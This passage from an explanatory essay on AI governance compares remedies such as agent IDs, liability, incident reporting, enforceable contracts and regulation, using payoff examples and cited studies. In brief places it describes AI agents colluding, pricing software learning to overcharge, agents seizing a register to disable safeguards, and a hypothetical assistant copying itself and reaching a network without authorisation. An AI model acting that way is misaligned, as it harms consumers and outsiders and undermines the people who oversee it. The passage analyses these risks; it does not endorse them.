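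Batch auctions pass Test B, because even a perfectly obedient trading system would have little reason to race. They might not have stopped the flash crash, since the fund's algorithm would still have sold regardless of price. Most large exchanges still use continuous trading, and Taiwan's switched to it from batch auctions in 2020. Exchanges make money by selling fast connections to traders, so few have a reason to end the race on their own.

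## Which remedies work under both explanations

It is hard to say how much of the flash crash came from a badly instructed algorithm and how much from traders racing to sell. A third position is that nobody can separate the two causes, because bad delegation and competition make each other worse. A firm that fears its rivals gives its AI agents more authority and fewer checks. Its agents can then act faster, which puts more pressure on those rivals to do the same.

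LaCroix offers the most systematic support for this position, arguing that an AI system can be misaligned in three ways:

- *Objectives:* the goal that developers give the system differs from what people want it to achieve.
- *Information:* people cannot see or check enough of what the system does.
- *Principals:* the system serves some people at the expense of others it affects.

All three occur in software that predicts where police should patrol. The stated aim is to reduce crime, but nobody can measure future crime, so developers use past arrests, which partly reflect where police were already patrolling. More patrols in a district lead to more arrests there, and those arrests feed the next prediction. The residents have the most reason to object, but they cannot inspect the system and had no say in its goal.

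Fixing one fault can make another worse. If developers consult more residents, they will find it harder to settle on a goal. If they try to measure crime more accurately, they may need more data and a more complicated model, which outsiders will find harder to check. LaCroix therefore treats alignment as a continuing matter of governance that engineers cannot finish alone. The remedies include ones for both delegation and coordination. Regulators, standards bodies and liability mainly influence objectives, audits and incident reports improve information, and public consultation widens the set of principals.

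LaCroix expects alignment to become harder as systems grow more general, are used in more settings and affect more people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because its goal is narrow and few people have a direct stake in it. LaCroix supports this claim with examples rather than measurements, and writes more about power within the setting where a system operates than about rivalry between firms.

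### Designing incentives for groups of agents

Research that treats a group of AI agents as a small economy gives more attention to rivalry. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways such groups fail: agents with the same goal may miscoordinate, agents with different goals may fight, and agents that ought to compete may collude. Capable agents can each serve their own principals well and still produce a disaster together. Hammond and colleagues expect private firms to do too little about these risks, because many are collective action problems in which each firm would pay for precautions that mostly benefit others.

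In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) want AI developers to borrow the methods economists have developed over decades for motivating workers nobody can watch. In one example, a mine owner cannot see how hard a miner works. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one third to two thirds, and any other find is worth $500. On a fixed wage, the miner has no reason to work hard, and the finds are worth $1,000 on average. A $100 bonus for a $2,000 find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and leaves the owner with about $1,433 on average after paying the bonus.

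The bonus passes Test A because it solves the owner's problem, but it fails Test B because it would not help a village downstream if the mine polluted the river. It also works only if the worker wants the reward, which is less certain for an AI agent.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the researchers behind *Intelligent AI Delegation*, proposes designing the market in which agents deal with one another. Suppose many agents share a database, and one agent fills it with near-copies of existing entries, making everyone's searches slower and less accurate. The market would charge a fee for each new entry that rises with its similarity to existing ones, so an entry that was 95% redundant would be expensive. The agent's owner would pay whether the agent had misread its instructions or followed them exactly, so nobody would need to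 establish which explanation applied. This is a good argument for the third position, but Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their proposed measures still need development.

But people who write laws or fund remedies usually have to choose where to start, and the distinction helps them choose. LaCroix accepts that the three kinds of misalignment have "analytical separability, not empirical independence", meaning that people can analyze them separately even though they occur together. An agency that can fund only one project could ask whether the owners of agents involved in recent incidents would have paid to prevent them. If most would have, the agency should start with better permissions and logs. If most would run the same risk again, it should start with inspectors and penalties. A court can use the same question to decide whether a firm should repair its agents or needs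 a reason to give them different orders.

### Nine remedies and two tests

In the table, "depends" marks a verdict that changes with the design of the remedy.

| Remedy | Test A: does a cautious principal get caution? | Test B: does it change what principals order? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity and logs | Yes. A cautious firm can trace a mistake and revoke a permission. | No. A firm loses nothing when records reveal a risky order, unless someone penalises it. |
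| Multi-principal oversight | Yes. A board that wants to respect outsiders can have its system count their interests. | Depends. A board can drop outsiders from a voluntary scheme but not from an enforced legal duty. |
| Voluntary human approval | Depends. Reviewers catch errors only if they have enough time and information. | No. A board under pressure can cancel the reviews. |
| Mandated human approval | Depends. The rule has to limit how much each reviewer checks. | Depends. Firms can overload reviewers unless the rule prevents it. |
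| Regulation | Depends. A rule helps a cautious firm if it specifies controls that work. | Depends. The expected penalty has to exceed the gain from breaking the rule. |
| Liability | No. A lawsuit gives a firm a reason to want better controls but does not supply them. | Depends. Courts have to reach the firm, and the firm has to be able to pay. |
| Standards | Yes. A tested method for containing agents helps firms that want to contain them. | Depends. A standard has little force until a law, court or insurer relies on it. |
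| Compute governance | No. A system trained on fewer chips is no more obedient. | Yes. A board cannot order a training run without the chips. |
| Agreements | No. A treaty between rivals does not make their systems follow instructions. | Depends. The parties need to detect a breach and make it costly. |

Four remedies can help under both explanations: multi-principal oversight, mandated human approval, regulation and standards. Each passes Test B only when somebody outside the firm can enforce it. Identity and voluntary approval help mainly when delegation is the problem, while liability, compute governance and agreements help mainly when competition is the problem.

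The verdicts don't measure the size of each effect. A chime that alerts an inattentive driver and a permit system for a whole state could each pass one test, even though one might save far more lives than the other. Neither test can detect a remedy that works only when combined with another.

### Identity combined with liability

Arbel and colleagues imagine a person in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults AI agents from several companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. An AI agent with an unfamiliar build number had authorised the connection, and nobody admits to running the agent. A court cannot consider whether anyone was careless until it knows who sent the agent.

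In the two-firm game, a careful firm earns 10 against a careful rival and 3 against a fast one. Suppose that a fast firm causes harm of 8 to outsiders, and that courts hold it liable 30% of the time when agents are hard to trace. The firm then expects to pay 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. If agents can be reliably identified and the chance of liability rises to 70%, the expected payment rises to 5.6.

| | Expected payment | Fast firm earns against a careful rival | Fast firm earns against a fast rival | Better choice |
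|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability, with or without identity | 0 | 14 | 6 | Fast |
| Liability without reliable identity | 2.4 | 11.6 | 3.6 | Fast |
| Liability with reliable identity | 5.6 | 8.4 | 0.4 | Careful |

The two measures change the firm's choice only when used together. A government that tried them one at a time would see no effect from either and might abandon both.

The market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues fits this reasoning, since fines backed by complete records reduced collusion and a written ban did not. But the experiment did not test records without fines, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

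The calculation assumes that the chance of liability is low because agents are hard to trace. Identifying agents would add little in Critch and Russell's story about predicted arrests, where the obstacle to liability is the number of contributors.

Even reliable identity would not restrain a firm too poor to pay the damages. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring a deposit before an agent takes on a high-stakes task. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the injured party or an insurance pool. A deposit of 8 would restore the full expected payment. A firm with assets of only 5 would have to find a backer or stay out of the market.

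### Contracts that agents cannot break

Firms might discipline one another without a court if their agents could make binding promises. Suppose the two firms sign a contract that automatically makes a firm pay its rival 5 if it goes fast while the rival is careful. Against a careful rival, going fast now earns 14 − 5 = 9, less than the 10 from being careful. Against a fast rival, being careful earns 3 + 5 = 8, more than the 6 from going fast. Both firms therefore choose to be careful and earn 10 each. They have reason to sign because they would otherwise earn 6 each.

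*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with other ways of sustaining cooperation. It had six language models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told each model to maximise its own points. On the scale below, 0% is how well the players would do if everyone were selfish, and 100% is how well they would do if everyone cooperated.

| Arrangement | Average result |
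|---|---|
| No help with cooperation | 7% |
| Changing partners, with a long record of each partner's past dealings | 23% |
| Changing partners, with a simpler record | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that players can ask to choose for them | 70% |
| Contracts that attach payments to actions | 80% |

The weak results for reputation matter for agent IDs. Buyers might cooperate less if they could look up an agent's whole history, as some supporters of IDs hope, than if they saw only a short summary. Payments made automatically worked much better than records that each player had to interpret.

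Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users switching to whichever models scored best. Without any mechanism to reward cooperation, the overall score fell to about 2%. With repeated play, mediation or contracts, it rose to 99% or more. So pressure to win need not make agents more harmful if the rules reward cooperation. But the score counts only the players' own gains, and two firms could use the same kind of contract to divide a market without giving their customers a vote.

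A contract also needs precise terms. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on a board game in which players pay coloured chips to cross coloured squares. Each player lacks one colour and may promise to cover the other's moves. Without contracts, players broke 32% of these promises on average, with rates ranging from 1% to 94% across models.

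On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% when a program carried out the agreed transfers, and 46% when the agreement was left in ordinary language for an AI judge to interpret. Both kinds of contract covered too few squares. Players with the ordinary-language version seem to have relied on it too heavily, and they made fewer of the extra trades they still needed.

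On boards where only one player needed help, the program-enforced contract raised the weaker player's score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. In an AI race, a company or state that is well ahead may therefore see no reason to sign such a contract. The models also played only copies of themselves, on a small board where a program could see every move. It is much harder for a program to determine whether a firm tested its new model carefully.

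### Shared records and duties for every rival

Incident records are a less ambitious remedy that works under both explanations. A careful firm can use them to avoid repeating another firm's mistake, and an insurer can use them to charge careless firms more. But firms may report too little. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a firm 1 and saves each of five rivals 0.5. The rivals save 2.5 in total, but the reporting firm gets none of it. Hammond and colleagues expect private firms to provide too few tools for reporting and monitoring, and think this may justify government support.

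Tomašev and colleagues would restrict the records to vetted overseers and approved monitoring systems, so that attackers could not use them to find weaknesses. But then insurers could not use the records to price risk. One compromise would give insurers the cause and cost of each incident but withhold the technical details of any flaw that has not been fixed.

A duty to run safety checks that applies to all rivals keeps firms from undercutting one another by skipping them. Tomašev and colleagues hope that buyers will pay more for agents with a safety certificate, but buyers are less likely to do so when the checks protect someone other than the buyer. They also propose requiring each agent to have an ID tied to a verified legal owner before it can enter the market.

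A useful law might require spending caps, automatic halts when activity surges, and human approval for a few irreversible actions. Requiring a person to approve every action would be a poor choice. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) recommends setting limits beforehand because people will often be unable to oversee agents in real time.

### When remedies work against each other

Making delegation safer can lead firms to delegate more. If better controls halved the harm from each task and firms then gave agents three times as many tasks, total harm would rise by half. Tomašev and colleagues warn of "hyper-adoption" if common standards make agents almost effortless to deploy, because the agent economy could then outgrow its safeguards. Strict liability would partly counteract this, because firms would also have to pay for the harm from the extra tasks.

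Binding commitments can also conflict with human control. A threat or promise is most credible when nobody can cancel it, which gives governments and firms a reason to remove the person who could. Hammond and colleagues cite Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were incapacitated. It could deter an attack, but a false trigger would have left little chance to stop the launch. Criminals could also use commitments, since ransomware victims would be more willing to pay if the attacker could prove that payment would restore their data. Hammond and colleagues therefore want limits on where agents may make commitments, and ways to renegotiate them when circumstances change.

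Infrastructure that helps investigators can also help a cartel. In the two-firm game, firms could sustain caution more easily when they discovered a breach at once. Firms that have agreed to keep prices high benefit from quick discovery in the same way. Pricing software can learn to charge too much just from market data, and a public log of every agent's transactions would give it more data. Regulators could withhold detailed logs from competitors, but customers and researchers would then find it harder to check the regulators' work.

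A central register of agents would also give its operator a lot of power, because whoever can revoke an ID can shut a competitor out of the market. Tomašev and colleagues worry that powerful people, or even a group of AI agents, could take control of such a register and disable the safeguards or turn them against others. Several linked registers would reduce this danger, but investigators would have to trace an agent across all of them. Hammond and colleagues recommend common standards that let different systems work together, so that users aren't locked in to one provider.

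The conflict between liability and disclosure affects the most promising combination. Arbel and colleagues think owners benefit from agents that are hard to trace. They offer no data for this, but the incentive is easy to calculate. Suppose that reporting an incident raises a firm's chance of being held liable from 30% to 70%. With the same harm of 8, the firm expects to pay 5.6 if it reports and 2.4 if it stays silent.

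A government could reward honesty by reducing the damages for firms that report, but reporting would be cheaper than silence only if the damages fell from 8 to 3.4 or less. A firm deciding whether to go fast would then expect to pay no more than 2.4, so it would go fast. A penalty for silence avoids this problem. If a firm caught hiding an incident had to pay an extra 11, silence would cost 0.3 × 19 = 5.7, slightly more than reporting, and firms would still do better to be careful from the start.

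Leniency makes more sense for small mistakes and near misses. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from people working in US aviation. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report to NASA within ten days, but this does not cover accidents or crimes.

### What each side would adopt first

Someone with a limited budget who blames bad delegation would start with agent IDs, narrow permissions and logs. A firm benefits from these even if its rivals do nothing, and standards bodies are making decisions now that will be hard to reverse once millions of agents depend on them. Human review of irreversible actions would come next, with test requests to check that the reviewers are paying attention. Multi-principal oversight could follow, beginning with systems such as those that decide welfare payments, where the people affected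 cannot switch to another provider. Liability and compute governance would come last, because on this view most owners already want their agents to behave well.

Someone who blames competition would first fund enforceable rules for the few companies that build the most capable models, along with liability and compulsory insurance. They would then fund auditors who can verify how those companies use their chips, because domestic limits and agreements with other countries both depend on such checks. Someone mainly worried about a race between states would reverse this order, because a foreign government can ignore an American court. Work on identity would receive money only where courts or inspectors lacked evidence.

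Supporters of the third position would adopt remedies in pairs, starting with agent IDs and liability. They would then require incident reports, with penalties for failing to file them, and later impose oversight duties on all competing firms. They would probably limit binding contracts between agents to low-stakes trade until someone had worked out how to prevent threats and cartels. The plan is vulnerable if a legislature adopts only half of a pair. If it funds agent IDs but rejects the liability law, the IDs will mostly help firms that were already careful. Starting in fields where liability already exists could reduce this risk. Banks, for example, must already refund many unauthorised payments, so better tracing of payment agents could start to change firms' decisions without a new liability law.
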